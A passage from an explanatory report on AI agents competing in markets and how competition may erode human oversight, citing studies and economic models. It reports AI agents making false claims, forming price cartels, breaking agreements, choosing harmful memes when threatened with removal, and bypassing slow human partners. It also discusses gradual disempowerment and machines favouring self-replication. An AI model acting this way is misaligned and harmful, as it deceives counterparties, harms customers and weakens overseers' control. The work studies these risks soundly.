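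One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and another charged one unit for every token they wrote. When an agent went bankrupt, the researchers replaced it with a new one, whose prompt was a reworded copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. For comparison, a third version had no payments and replaced two agents at random each round. The table shows averages for the first and last rounds, over ten runs of each version.

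| Version | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Random replacement | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the market that charged for tokens, an agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth. Agents lasted longer if their prompts discouraged them from showing their work. Surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory." In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from the same founder.

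Nobody told the agents what the market paid for, whether their answers were right or that they could go bankrupt. They were not deliberately giving up accuracy to win, so role-play cannot explain the result. Accuracy fell because the model does better at arithmetic when it writes out the steps, and each step cost money. The researchers chose the task because they expected this connection. Other connections between profitable traits and important ones may be harder to predict.

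The loss of quality also depended on customers paying for wrong answers. When wrong answers were fined, an agent had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and the same copying procedure produced much better work. Some of that improvement may have come from the rewording, since accuracy also rose under random replacement, although that rise could be due to chance. If the wholesaler copies its cheapest purchasing agent, purchasing will probably get worse mainly in the areas nobody checks. An operator can also read a prompt before copying it, and a sensible one would notice an instruction to skip the work.

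### When training rewards what won

Training can similarly pass on bad habits, but it changes the model itself instead of its instructions. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages, and twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, picked their favorite. The researchers trained the model on the majority's choice and, in one version, also taught it to predict the audience's comments.

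The table covers the version with comments. The win rate is how often simulated audiences preferred the trained model's message to the untrained model's. GPT-4o checked the messages for misrepresentation in the sales task and for disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False content before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% to 2.60% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% to 1.27% |
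| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% to 6.41% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% to 7.23% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% to 5.53% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% to 4.79% |

False content usually increased, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. One trained model advertised a watch case made of "soft and flexible silicone," when the product description did not mention silicone. But most of the rates stayed low. Llama's 14.0% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three extra pitches per thousand. The paper's summary pairs that figure with a 6.3% gain in sales, but that gain came from the model trained without comments, whose misrepresentation rose by only 5.7%.

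False claims did not reliably help the models win, either. Training without comments raised Qwen's misrepresentation rate from 0.91% to 1.43%, but the trained model won almost exactly half of its sales contests against the untrained version. Llama became more popular on social media while its disinformation fell. The gain in persuasiveness seems real in at least one case, because human participants preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons.

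Both messages in each training contest came from the same model, so the model was not reacting to a more successful competitor. The experiment shows what can happen when a developer trains a model on the choices of an audience that cannot check the facts. The simulated customers saw only the pitches, but a real customer could return a watch case that turns out not to be silicone. A developer could also penalize false claims during training, which this experiment did not do.

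### Agents that compete in the same market

Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena more closely resembles a business with rivals. Several agents, usually four, run competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Each starts with $500, pays $2 a day and tries to make as much profit as possible. The agents can see each other's prices and stock, trade with each other and send emails.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,583 emails that 13 models sent during 20 of these simulations. An AI judge classified 12.6% as misaligned because they contained false claims, manipulation, threats or proposals to collude. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited such conduct.

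Twelve of the models had also run a simulated vending business alone. They made an average of $3,076 alone and $1,447 among competitors, and nine of the twelve made less among competitors. Competition normally lowers profit, so this comparison does not show that it makes agents behave worse. The researchers could not compare how often agents sent competitors misleading emails, because an agent working alone has no competitors.

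Many of the misaligned emails may have been mistakes. About 65% contained false statements of fact, often about past payments or deliveries. The judge looked for deceptive intent in the reasoning behind 131 of these emails and confirmed it in none, although it could read only summaries of the reasoning. The agents could have checked every false claim about a payment against bank records, which they had often looked at within the previous day. Without the emails with false statements, the misaligned share falls to 4.4%.

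When an agent promised in a misaligned email to send money or goods, it kept the promise 57% of the time, compared with 32% for promises in neutral emails. An agent that offers stock to a rival in return for a higher price may well deliver the stock.

Agents were more likely to send a misaligned email to a competitor that had recently sent them one. The odds were 1.65 times as high, which would raise a 10% rate to about 15%. The link remained when Li and colleagues compared each agent with its own usual conduct, but a difficult negotiation might have led both agents to mislead each other. Agents also sent more misaligned emails when their stock was low, though this link was weaker when other AI judges classified the emails.

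Falling revenue made no detectable difference, but only 196 emails had the data needed for that test. Models that earned more when working alone were no more or less likely to mislead. In these markets, a competitor's behavior seems to have mattered more than how well it was doing.

Results of individual rounds vary by model. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 sent competitors to expensive suppliers and formed a cartel that raised the price of bottled water to $3, Futurism reported. In April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with "clean tactics," according to a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that appears in Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). Altman has an obvious interest in the result, but if his description is accurate, an honest agent can win.

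Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes a later round in which Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only model to initiate price collusion. Opus 4.8 had largely dropped the deceptive tactics of earlier Claude models, but Fable 5 took them up again. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. The three models faced the same kind of competition, so differences in training probably explain much of why they behaved differently.

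In July, three agents were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle when GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody charge less than $2.15. After the others agreed, Sol charged $2.14, according to a TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. This reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64 and undercut any agent that kept the agreement.

According to TechFeed, Sol finished that round with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Opus 5 had broken 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. The trade publication Vending Times (2026) puts Opus 5 first with $11,182, but TechFeed gives that figure as Opus 5's average when it ran a business alone. If TechFeed is right, the agent that broke the most agreements came second, but a single round is too little evidence to tell whether breaking agreements makes an agent more money. The number of broken agreements is also not a good measure of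 harm, because buyers pay less when a firm breaks a promise to keep prices high.

### When an agent may lose its place

The threat of removal can change an agent's conduct even without a rival. *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) had ten models choose memes to post in online communities, where popular posts earned points called karma. Some of the memes were harmful, such as those with slurs or false claims about a public figure.

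In the high-pressure version, the researchers raised the karma target, blamed the agent for a history of losses and warned that it would leave the simulation if it missed the target. All ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.83 percentage points. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 39% to 61%, and the small Mistral model's rose from 31% to 38%.

Further tests on three of the models separated the kinds of pressure:

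| Change to the instructions | Change in harmful choices, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Asking for as much karma as possible | −2.0 |
| Threatening language alone | −3.0 |
| A higher target, with no threat of removal | −1.0 |
| Removal for missing the target, in calm language | +9.2 |
| More aggressive wording, added to the removal rule | +2.0 |

Only the removal rule had an effect clearly distinguishable from chance, and its true size could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. A firm that tells its agent to aim higher may therefore have less to worry about than one that says it will replace the agent for missing a target.

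When the same three models advised a client under the same pressure, they recommended harmful memes even more often than they had chosen them for themselves, by an average of 9.1 points. The agents therefore do not seem to have been protecting only themselves. They may have believed that offensive posts attract attention and are worth the risk when a target matters.

That belief was wrong in this market. A harmful meme in a suitable community earned six times its base score 70% of the time. Moderators removed it the other 30% of the time, and it then lost four times its base score. On average it earned 0.7 × 6 − 0.3 × 4 = 3 times its base score, while a good harmless meme earned six times. The prompt did not include these figures, but it did include a warning that moderators might remove harmful posts. Even an owner who cared only about karma would have preferred the harmless memes, so the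 agents failed their owner as well as the public.

Other experiments combine the threat of removal with direct competition. *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested four leading models of the time on tasks in a group discussion. In the competitive version, the researchers told the models that the discussion was a zero-sum game with one winner and that the loser would be "removed from the platform." An AI judge scored their answers for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery.

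On persuasive essays, the average score for this behavior rose from 0.27 to 1.18, while a measure of factual accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.26. On search questions with a definite answer, the behavior score rose only from 0.07 to 0.19. Agents seem to compete by boasting mainly when it is hard to tell who is right. Comments from a neutral judge on the quality of each essay reduced the behavior score to 0.71. But when a neutral judge commented on answers to the search questions, the share of correct answers fell from 20% to 10%, possibly because the debaters agreed too soon.

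Boasting in a debate is much less serious than lying to a supplier. The prompt also told the models they were in a contest, so they may simply have written the way contestants talk.

### Whether a rival's success matters by itself

None of these experiments varied only what an agent knew about a rival's results. Ma and colleagues varied whether debaters faced the threat of removal, but the debaters could read each other's proposals either way. The vending study compared businesses with and without competitors, which also changes how many customers each machine gets. Bichler and colleagues varied whether their pricing agents could see a rival's prices, but they also varied how often the agents changed their own.

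In one part of MemeEconomy, ten agents played in a tournament where they could see each other's karma. Sakib and colleagues report that agents above the median position chose harmful memes 37.2% of the time and those below it 37.8%, which suggests that falling behind had no effect. These figures are hard to reconcile with the final standings, in which the top five agents had chosen harmful memes 29% of the time on average and the bottom five 63%. Even the gap in the final standings would not show that low rank causes bad conduct, because harmful memes lost karma and could have caused the low rank.

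Researchers could run a better test by giving identical agents the same market and a scoreboard filled in at random. Some agents would see a rival far ahead, some would see it far behind and some would see no scores. The wholesaler could do this on a small scale by running the southern agent on last month's data with different figures for the northern branch, then comparing the prices it sets.

The evidence that people react to a rival's success is stronger. Many participants in Normann and colleagues' study gave up money, apparently to beat the other player. When the southern agent pulls ahead, the northern manager may be the one who starts a price war.

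Role-play could explain some of the misconduct in the threat and vending experiments. A model may treat a simulated market as a game, just as someone may bluff at poker but not lie to colleagues. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* reports that the models in the July vending round knew they were in a simulation.

The further tests in MemeEconomy count against the simplest version of the role-play explanation, because dramatic language made little difference. Pressure also still raised harmful choices, by 15.6 points for GPT-5.1 and 18.8 for Gemini 3 Flash, when Sakib and colleagues dropped the form on which agents stated their beliefs and goals before each choice. But a removal rule may itself make a task feel like a game. Even if role-play fully explains the effect, an agent could behave the same way in a real negotiation with instructions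 that resemble the game's.

The vending agents had orders to make a profit but no rules of conduct, while a careful employer would provide both. Such rules might reduce misconduct, although El and Zou's instructions to be truthful did not stop false claims from increasing during training.

### Agents that stop waiting for people

An agent may also turn away from human partners because they are slow. Burgess (2026) argues this in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* using promise theory, which treats people and machines as independent agents that can promise only their own behavior. An agent waiting for a person's answer may conclude after a certain time that the person has broken a promise, and go elsewhere. Burgess thinks that without strict constraints, agents have "nothing to gain from interacting with slow humans" if a good enough alternative is available online.

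Suppose the southern agent needs 100 cases of olive oil. The northern manager has spare stock at $40 a case but takes three hours to reply, while a supplier's software offers the oil at $43 within a second. Buying from the supplier costs an extra $300. If the agent's instructions set the cost of delay at $50 an hour, waiting costs $150 and the agent should wait. At $150 an hour, waiting costs $450 and the agent should buy from the supplier.

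The agent follows its instructions in both cases, but the owner benefits only if the instructions set the cost of delay correctly. If the operator sets it too high, human partners will look more expensive than they are. The manager's branch then keeps its unsold oil, and its results get worse for a reason unrelated to how well the manager buys or sells.

Burgess presents no data for this argument. In the simulated Magentic Marketplace, buying agents preferred the first offer, which gives the argument some support because a person competing with software would rarely be first. However, that experiment had no human sellers, and an operator can tell an agent to wait for several offers before choosing.

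Agents can also bypass a person without going to anyone else. Burgess points out that reusing past behavior is faster than waiting for a new decision. If the northern manager refused to lend tomatoes in June, the southern agent might assume the same answer in September and never ask, even if the manager by then has more tomatoes than the branch can sell.

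## How competition can remove human control that nobody chose to give up

An agent that stops asking a slow manager takes a decision away from that manager, even if nobody in the firm intended it. Competition can do the same on a larger scale. If a firm drops a human check because it costs more than it saves the firm, rivals that keep theirs have higher costs.

### What a human reviewer is worth

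Suppose the wholesaler's agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong and each error costs $2,000, so the expected loss is $20 per decision. Having a human review a decision costs $6 and catches 80% of errors, which prevents $16 of that loss.

A firm often bears only part of such a loss. A restaurant that receives mislabeled sauce may have to close for a day, while the wholesaler only refunds the sauce. The table shows what the review is worth per decision if the wholesaler bears 30% of the loss.

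| | Everyone together | The wholesaler alone |
|---|---|---|
| Loss the review prevents | $16.00 | $4.80 |
| Cost of the review | $6.00 | $6.00 |
| Gain from keeping the review | $10.00 | −$1.20 |

The wholesaler saves $1.20 per decision by dropping the review, while its customers and suppliers lose $11.20. The wholesaler would keep the reviewer only if it bore more than 37.5% of the loss (6 ÷ 16). This is one argument for making operators liable for their agents' errors.

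Dropping a review is sometimes the right decision. If the agent improves until it gets fewer than 0.375% of decisions wrong, the review costs more than it saves, even counting everyone's losses. But a wholesaler that bears 30% of the loss will stop reviewing as soon as the error rate falls below 1.25%. Between those two rates, the wholesaler drops a review that would still save more than it costs when everyone's losses are counted.

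One person in an organization can also benefit from AI while another gets extra work. A programmer who writes code with AI saves time, and a colleague then has to review the code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% of respondents reported having more proposed changes to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured by the number of code changes each engineer merged into the company's software. Output per developer roughly doubled by the tenth month. The number of proposed changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times.

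| Share of proposed changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change | 89% | 68% |
| An AI tool reviewed the change | about 19% | about 84% |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

People at the company reviewed more than before, but the code arrived faster than they could read it. The target measured how many changes were merged, not how carefully people checked them, so the company could meet it while human review became less thorough.

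The lost reviews may not have been catching many problems, since developers reversed about the same share of changes as before and follow-up fixes did not increase. But these measures are coarse and would miss a security hole that nobody has found yet. The study shows that human review can shrink under pressure for output, but not that this did any harm.

The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 179 prominent AI developers and 45 larger organizations with notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of code changes with no detectable AI use, and the share was typically about eight percentage points lower for AI-assisted changes. By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of code had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and to 46% for the others. The decline for the others may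 mean that reviewers have less time for everything, although some of those changes probably contained undetected AI-written code.

### When agents produce more than people can check

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) extends this problem to the whole economy. The cost of automating a task falls quickly as computing gets cheaper, but the cost of verifying the result falls slowly because it depends on people's time and experience. More tasks therefore become cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm can profit by using unchecked agents for these tasks while others bear much of the risk.

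The result could be what Catalini and colleagues call a "Hollow Economy," in which measured output rises sharply but less of it is useful to people. The wholesaler's agent might file hundreds of complete supplier assessments on time each week without anyone reading them, and still miss the one supplier about to go bankrupt.

Good reviewers may also become scarcer. Junior employees learn to judge work by doing it, so a firm that gives agents all its routine purchasing will have fewer people in ten years who can spot a bad purchase. Senior employees record what they know in data that helps train their replacements.

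Suppose an AI reviewer does the checking instead, at 10 cents per decision, and catches 60% of errors. The review and the remaining losses then total $8.10 per decision, compared with $10 for a human reviewer. But an AI reviewer may miss the same errors the agent does. If it catches only 20% of them, the total is $16.10. A wholesaler that bears 30% of the loss would buy the AI review in either case, since even the worse reviewer saves it $1.20 per decision for 10 cents. The wholesaler would need a person to check a sample of decisions to learn which reviewer it has.

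Catalini and colleagues do not think a hollow economy is inevitable. If the capacity to verify work grows along with the capacity to produce it, firms could compete by offering results they can certify and insure. This argument is theoretical. The code-review studies support only its starting point, that output can grow faster than human checking.

### From one firm to a whole market

Selection pressure is the tendency of more successful processes to be copied, funded or expanded, whatever made them successful. It can change a market even if no agent responds to a rival's success. Suppose agents run 10% of the processes in a market and people run the rest. The odds of a process being agent-run are the agent-run share divided by the human-run share, or 1 to 9. If the agent-run processes grow faster by a constant rate s each quarter, then

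odds after t quarters = (1 ÷ 9) × (1 + s)ᵗ

To reach 90% of the market, agent-run processes need odds of 9 to 1, which is 81 times the starting odds. This takes 90 quarters, or a little over 22 years, if s is 5%, and about 6 years if s is 20%. These growth rates are invented for illustration, and the results are not a forecast.

Competition can shift control from people to agents even if no owner replaces a person with an agent. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, uses an equation from evolutionary biology to separate selection between firms from selection within them. Suppose two firms are the same size, and agents run 20% of the processes in one and 80% in the other. If the second firm grows by half and the first stays the same size, agents' share of all the processes rises from 50% to 56%, even though neither firm has moved any work from people to agents. Each firm may also give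 more of its budget to its fastest-growing branch, which would raise agents' share further if agents run more of that branch than of the rest of the firm.

The calculation assumes that the advantage never shrinks, but it might if agents take the easy work first. If the advantage is 5% a quarter when agents run 10% of the market, and falls by one percentage point for every further 10 points of market share, it reaches zero when agents run 60%, and the market settles there. The remaining customers might be like the hospital that needs allergen-free stock twice a year and wants a manager who remembers. The process would also stop or reverse if firms had to pay for enough of their agents' errors to cancel the savings from dropping review.

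However, a firm that drops human review can do well for years before it makes a ruinous mistake. Suppose each such firm has a 5% chance of making one per year. After five years, about 77 of 100 will have avoided one. They will have had lower costs than their careful rivals throughout, and investors who look only at results will tend to choose them.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), makes the best-known argument that such pressures could end human control. It argues that people could lose control without a takeover, a conspiracy among machines or a sudden jump in AI's abilities. This differs from most stories about AI takeover, in which a machine suddenly seizes power.

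The argument starts from two reasons the economy serves people now. People steer it deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company, and it depends on their work, which a country would lose if it neglected them. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas gain from supplying it, and because the buyer has money, usually from a job. About 60% of US national income has gone to workers for more than a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy.

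If AI does the work better and more cheaply, the protection people get from being needed as workers weakens. Wages stop being the main way that money reaches people, and strikes by workers who aren't needed have little effect. A company that requires strict human oversight will probably fall behind one that lets agents decide. Firms also have less reason to train people for work they expect to automate, which makes people even less competitive.

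Kulveit and colleagues think voters may not be able to stop this, because the same weakening could spread through government and culture. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages depends less on its citizens, and companies that gain from automation can spend some of the proceeds on lobbying and on shaping public opinion. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that governments can redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. Both could be right at different times, since a government can redistribute income most easily while it still needs its voters.

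People can lose control of the economy without becoming poor. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people grow richer but direct a shrinking part of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. The case for relative disempowerment is stronger because it requires only that the AI-run part of the economy grow faster than the rest. Absolute disempowerment also requires that redistribution and property rights fail.

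The handover may look ordinary at first. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that people will compete against teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete against independent agents. The northern manager's first serious rival might be another manager who uses an agent well.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how the pressures could reinforce one another but don't estimate how strong each one is. The code-review evidence fits their claim that AI may work too fast and on too large a scale for people to oversee, but it doesn't show that firms with less oversight take customers from firms with more.

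### Machines that make more machines

*Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models part of this worry mathematically. In the model, machines produce both consumer goods and new machines, and each machine's software determines how its output is divided between them. New machines inherit the software of the machine that built them. Software that diverts a little more output to making machines therefore spreads faster, and people get fewer goods.

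Prices can prevent this if buyers can see exactly what software a machine runs. In that case, machines that build too many copies of themselves sell for less, so profit-seeking firms use fewer of them. But if buyers' information about the software is even slightly imperfect, the only stable outcome is that machines make only more machines and people consume nothing.

The reason is that small deviations are disproportionately hard to detect. Suppose that diverting an extra share d of output speeds up a machine's spread by d, while lower prices slow it by 100 × d². These numbers are invented, but they have the shape of the result:

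| Extra output diverted | Boost to spread | Drag from lower prices | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 1.00 | Dies out |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.0001 | Spreads |

Once a small deviation has spread, another can build on it, until little is left for people.

The model leaves out some obvious defenses. Its machines pass on their own software, including any errors, whereas a real firm could install a fresh copy of a tested program on every new machine. A government could also limit how much electricity goes to building machines. The useful lesson is that a market can punish large, visible failures of control and still let small ones accumulate, which is a narrower claim than the catastrophic ending suggests.

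Selection can also work in people's favor. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models AI systems that spread when people deploy more copies of them. Some copies spend resources on helping people, and others spend everything on spreading. Copies of one system share software and computers, so a single fault can disable most of them at once, and people then choose which to restore. If they restore the helpful ones, helping people makes a copy more likely to recover from such a fault.

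Suppose that in a normal year selfish copies multiply by 1.5 and helpful ones by 1.1. The table shows, again with illustrative numbers, how much a system grows over four normal years and one year with a shared failure.

| What survives the failure | All selfish | Half helpful | All helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| People restore 90% of helpful copies and 10% of selfish ones | 0.51 | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| People cannot tell them apart and restore 50% of each | 2.53 | 1.43 | 0.73 |
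| Copies restore themselves, 90% of each | 4.56 | 2.57 | 1.32 |

When people reward the right copies, the mixed system grows fastest and a purely selfish one shrinks. The mixed system loses this advantage if people judge badly or if AI systems no longer depend on them.

Lo and Zhao add that good judging may not last, because it takes effort and everyone benefits from better-behaved AI, so each person would rather leave the judging to others. The wholesaler has the same reason to drop its reviewer. Harsh penalties can't reliably replace good judging, because when evaluation is imperfect they can favor systems that only look compliant or that evade control.

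### Unequal agents and unequal wealth

People can also lose control to other people who have better agents. If a good agent wins better deals, its owner gets richer and can afford an even better one, while those on the other side of the deals fall behind.

Suppose the best negotiating agent costs $5,000 a year and improves its owner's deals by 2%. It pays for itself only if the owner makes deals worth more than $250,000 a year, so a restaurant chain would buy it but a family café that spends $80,000 a year on supplies would not. When the two compete for the same tomatoes, the chain gets them more cheaply and can spend the savings on another restaurant. If the agent cost $500 a year, it would pay for itself on deals worth more than $25,000, so it would be worth buying for the café too.

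Some evidence supports the first step, that better agents get better deals. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices and did not notice. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) offers a more controlled way to study such gaps. Language models bargain over real consumer products, one as buyer and one as seller, so researchers can change one agent and compare the prices.

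A gap in one round of bargaining will grow in later rounds only if the winners can turn their gains into better agents that others cannot afford, and if the price of a given level of AI ability stays high. Competition among AI suppliers tends to lower that price. A growing gap is most plausible where the advantage depends on something the winners can use money to keep scarce, such as private data or the computing power to have an agent think longer about every deal.

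### Why people may keep control

The case for a loss of control usually assumes that better agents will beat people. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, show that a team of people can outproduce agents that are better than any of its members working alone. In their example, coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers score the reverse. Because a product needs both skills, a firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its average scores, which weights the weaker skill heavily:

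competence = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ coding + 1 ÷ writing)

A coder alone has a competence of 1.8. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 at each skill, so its competence is 5. Suppose an AI agent scores 4 at both skills. It beats any of these people individually, but a team of its copies still averages 4, so the mixed human team beats the AI team.

The team's output also depends on coordination, meaning how well its members build on each other's work. In the example, the most productive size for a firm is

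best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − coordination) − 1

With coordination at 0.75, the best firm size is 6 members. At 0.97 it is about 57, and it grows without limit as coordination approaches 1. Agents that coordinated well enough could form one giant firm that outcompetes the human ones, and the change could be sudden.

Imas and colleagues cite tests in which systems of several agents failed at 41% to 87% of their tasks, often because information got lost between agents. They also report that OpenAI researchers found it hard to get thousands of agents to divide up mathematical work. Even so, developers are trying to run very large numbers of agents. Lo and Zhao mention that in September 2026 OpenAI reported running roughly 10,000 at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. If these efforts produce agents that coordinate better, human teams will lose some of their advantage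 in coordination.

Producing more than AI agents does not protect people's pay. In the example, the human team makes about 13.8 units per member, and each member earns 4.13. If anyone could run the AI agent for 1 per copy, competition would lower the price of output until the revenue from a copy's 11 units just covered that cost. Each person would still produce more than a copy, but would earn only about 1.25.

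Customers may also want things that only people can provide. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, argues that even a mild preference for human-made goods can keep a large share of income going to workers. Suppose machines make 100 units of something worth $1 each. If they double production and the value of each unit falls to 40 cents, spending on it drops from $100 to $80. As machines multiply and the number of people does not, more and more spending could go to things that people provide, such as live music or a chef's cooking. This would preserve people's income more than their control over how firms allocate goods, but Kulveit and colleagues include income among the means of control they expect people to lose.

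Buyers might even refuse to buy from AI agents that make better products. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in which a person can make something worth 1 per dollar or buy an AI agent's version worth 1.5. The agent receives the money and later spends it back. If the agent spends everything it has with the person, someone who always buys holds only half the money on average and gets 0.75 per period, while someone who never buys gets 1. Buying makes sense only if the agent's version is worth at least twice as much. A whole country might reason this way, but one household's spending hardly affects its own future income, so an ordinary shopper will choose whichever product is better value.

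### Whether owners keep control through property

People could give up most decisions and still own the agents, the firms and the profits. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) similarly argues that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI. Shareholders already do something like this when they let managers run a company.

An agent can take extra benefits, which economists call agency rents, because its principal cannot see everything it does. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argues that these rents are usually modest and that research on delegation gives no reason to expect smarter agents to take more. Economists' models typically assume perfectly rational agents, and principals still gain from hiring them. Hanson compares people to a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers and isn't obviously worse off with cleverer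 ones.

Carlier and Davidson reviewed the same research in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* and found it less reassuring. Rents depend on how complex the task is, how well the principal can monitor the work and how much agents compete for it. Few models include a principal who is less capable than the agent, and they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that courts will enforce contracts and that the principal knows everything the agent could do. The research therefore neither supports predictions of a catastrophe nor rules one out.

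Modest rents can still shift control over time. Suppose all wealth earns 10% a year, and agents keep a tenth of the return on human-owned wealth as rent and reinvest it for their own purposes. Human wealth then grows at 9% a year. After 50 years people are about 74 times richer, but their share of all wealth has fallen from 100% to 63%. This is relative disempowerment, and many owners would happily accept it. The shift requires that agents can keep resources, which the law does not currently let them do in their own name. Competition between agents could also push the rents toward zero.

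Property rights protect owners only if others respect them. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that property and contract rights are secure only while AI gains more from trading with people than from taking what they have. As AI comes to need people less, the gains from trade shrink toward zero, and deterring theft depends more on what AI would lose in a conflict. This argument applies to AI systems that pursue their own goals and could defeat the police. It does not apply to an agent that faithfully serves its owner, although that agent could still help its owner take from others.

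### The assumption that divides the two sides

*AI as Normal Technology*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world without escaping human control. On this view, firms have good business reasons to avoid agents they cannot control. For example, if a wholesaler's agent orders ten times too much fish, the wholesaler will stop it from making purchases long before a regulator intervenes.

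The disagreement is about whether giving up human control lowers a process's profits and growth, which decide whether it spreads. If it does, competition protects control. The fish example and the case of a human team that outproduces the agents both rely on this assumption. If the harm falls on customers, arrives years later or is too small to affect the firm's market performance, competition rewards firms that give up control.

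Whether competition pushes firms to remove people probably varies from one decision to another. At Zalando, profit fell when a trial blocked the managers' better discounts, so the retailer had a financial reason to keep those managers involved. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, human review declined with no visible increase in reversed changes, so the company had little reason to restore it. Neither study ran long enough to show whether firms that kept more people in charge lost business to firms that kept fewer.

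## Rules for those who operate agents

Competition rewards a firm for dropping human control when other people bear the resulting losses. Lawmakers can shift those losses back to the firm. They can also address conflicts of interest within the firm, such as when a director uses an agent to earn a bigger bonus. Most of their tools are old ones designed for employees, brokers and companies, and some work differently when software makes the decisions.

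### A duty of loyalty

People who act for others often owe them a duty of loyalty, meaning they must put the other person's interests first and may not profit secretly from their position. The wholesaler's operations director owes this duty to the owner, much as an investment adviser owes it to a client. The duty addresses the conflict between an operator and a principal, and it must fall on the operator because an AI agent has no legal standing and the owner cannot sue it.

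Breaches are hard to prove, because a director who cuts prices to earn a bigger bonus can claim to have done it to make a rival sell less. A firm can check this excuse more easily if the director has to write down the expected effect on profit before changing the agent's goal. If the director predicted that the rival would cut back and it didn't, the owner can ask why the director kept the new goal.

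A shop usually owes its customers no duty of loyalty. A travel site's AI assistant is harder to classify, because it works for the site but talks to the customer like an adviser. Legislators could extend the duty to any firm that presents an agent as working for the user. The site could then no longer use its assistant to steer customers toward sponsoring airlines. It would also lose the commissions that pay for the assistant, so it might start charging customers to use it.

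An agent's duty of loyalty to its owner does not protect outsiders. A perfectly loyal agent may still help its owner overcharge a restaurant. In a delegation game, where people act through agents, the duty reduces control failures (an agent not acting as its owner wants) but not cooperation failures (agents not working well together).

### Disclosing conflicts

A milder rule lets operators keep a conflict of interest but makes them disclose it. In 2023, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed something stricter for brokers and investment advisers that use predictive analytics, including AI, in their dealings with investors. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) explains that the proposal aimed to stop firms from using the technology to influence investors in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investor. Swan and Appelman's *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending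 Rule Proposals* (2025) notes that firms would have had to evaluate their conflicts. They would then have had to eliminate or neutralize any that put the firm ahead of the investor, so disclosure would not have been enough.

The rule never took effect, because the SEC withdrew it in June 2025 along with 13 other proposals. According to the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the commission does not intend to finalize the rule and would have to issue a new proposal to return to the subject. Investment advisers still owe their clients a duty of loyalty under older law, whatever software they use.

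Disclosure alone may change little. Labels and a warning had no clear effect on what people chose in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment.

Disclosure helps more when the person who receives it can change the arrangement. The wholesaler's owner can change the director's bonus, whereas a shopper has no say in a travel site's commission contract. Suppose the owner learns why the agent cut the price of canned tomatoes and changes the bonus from 1% of sales to 5% of profit. The price cut lowers monthly profit from $10,000 to $7,500, so it would now reduce the bonus from $500 to $375.

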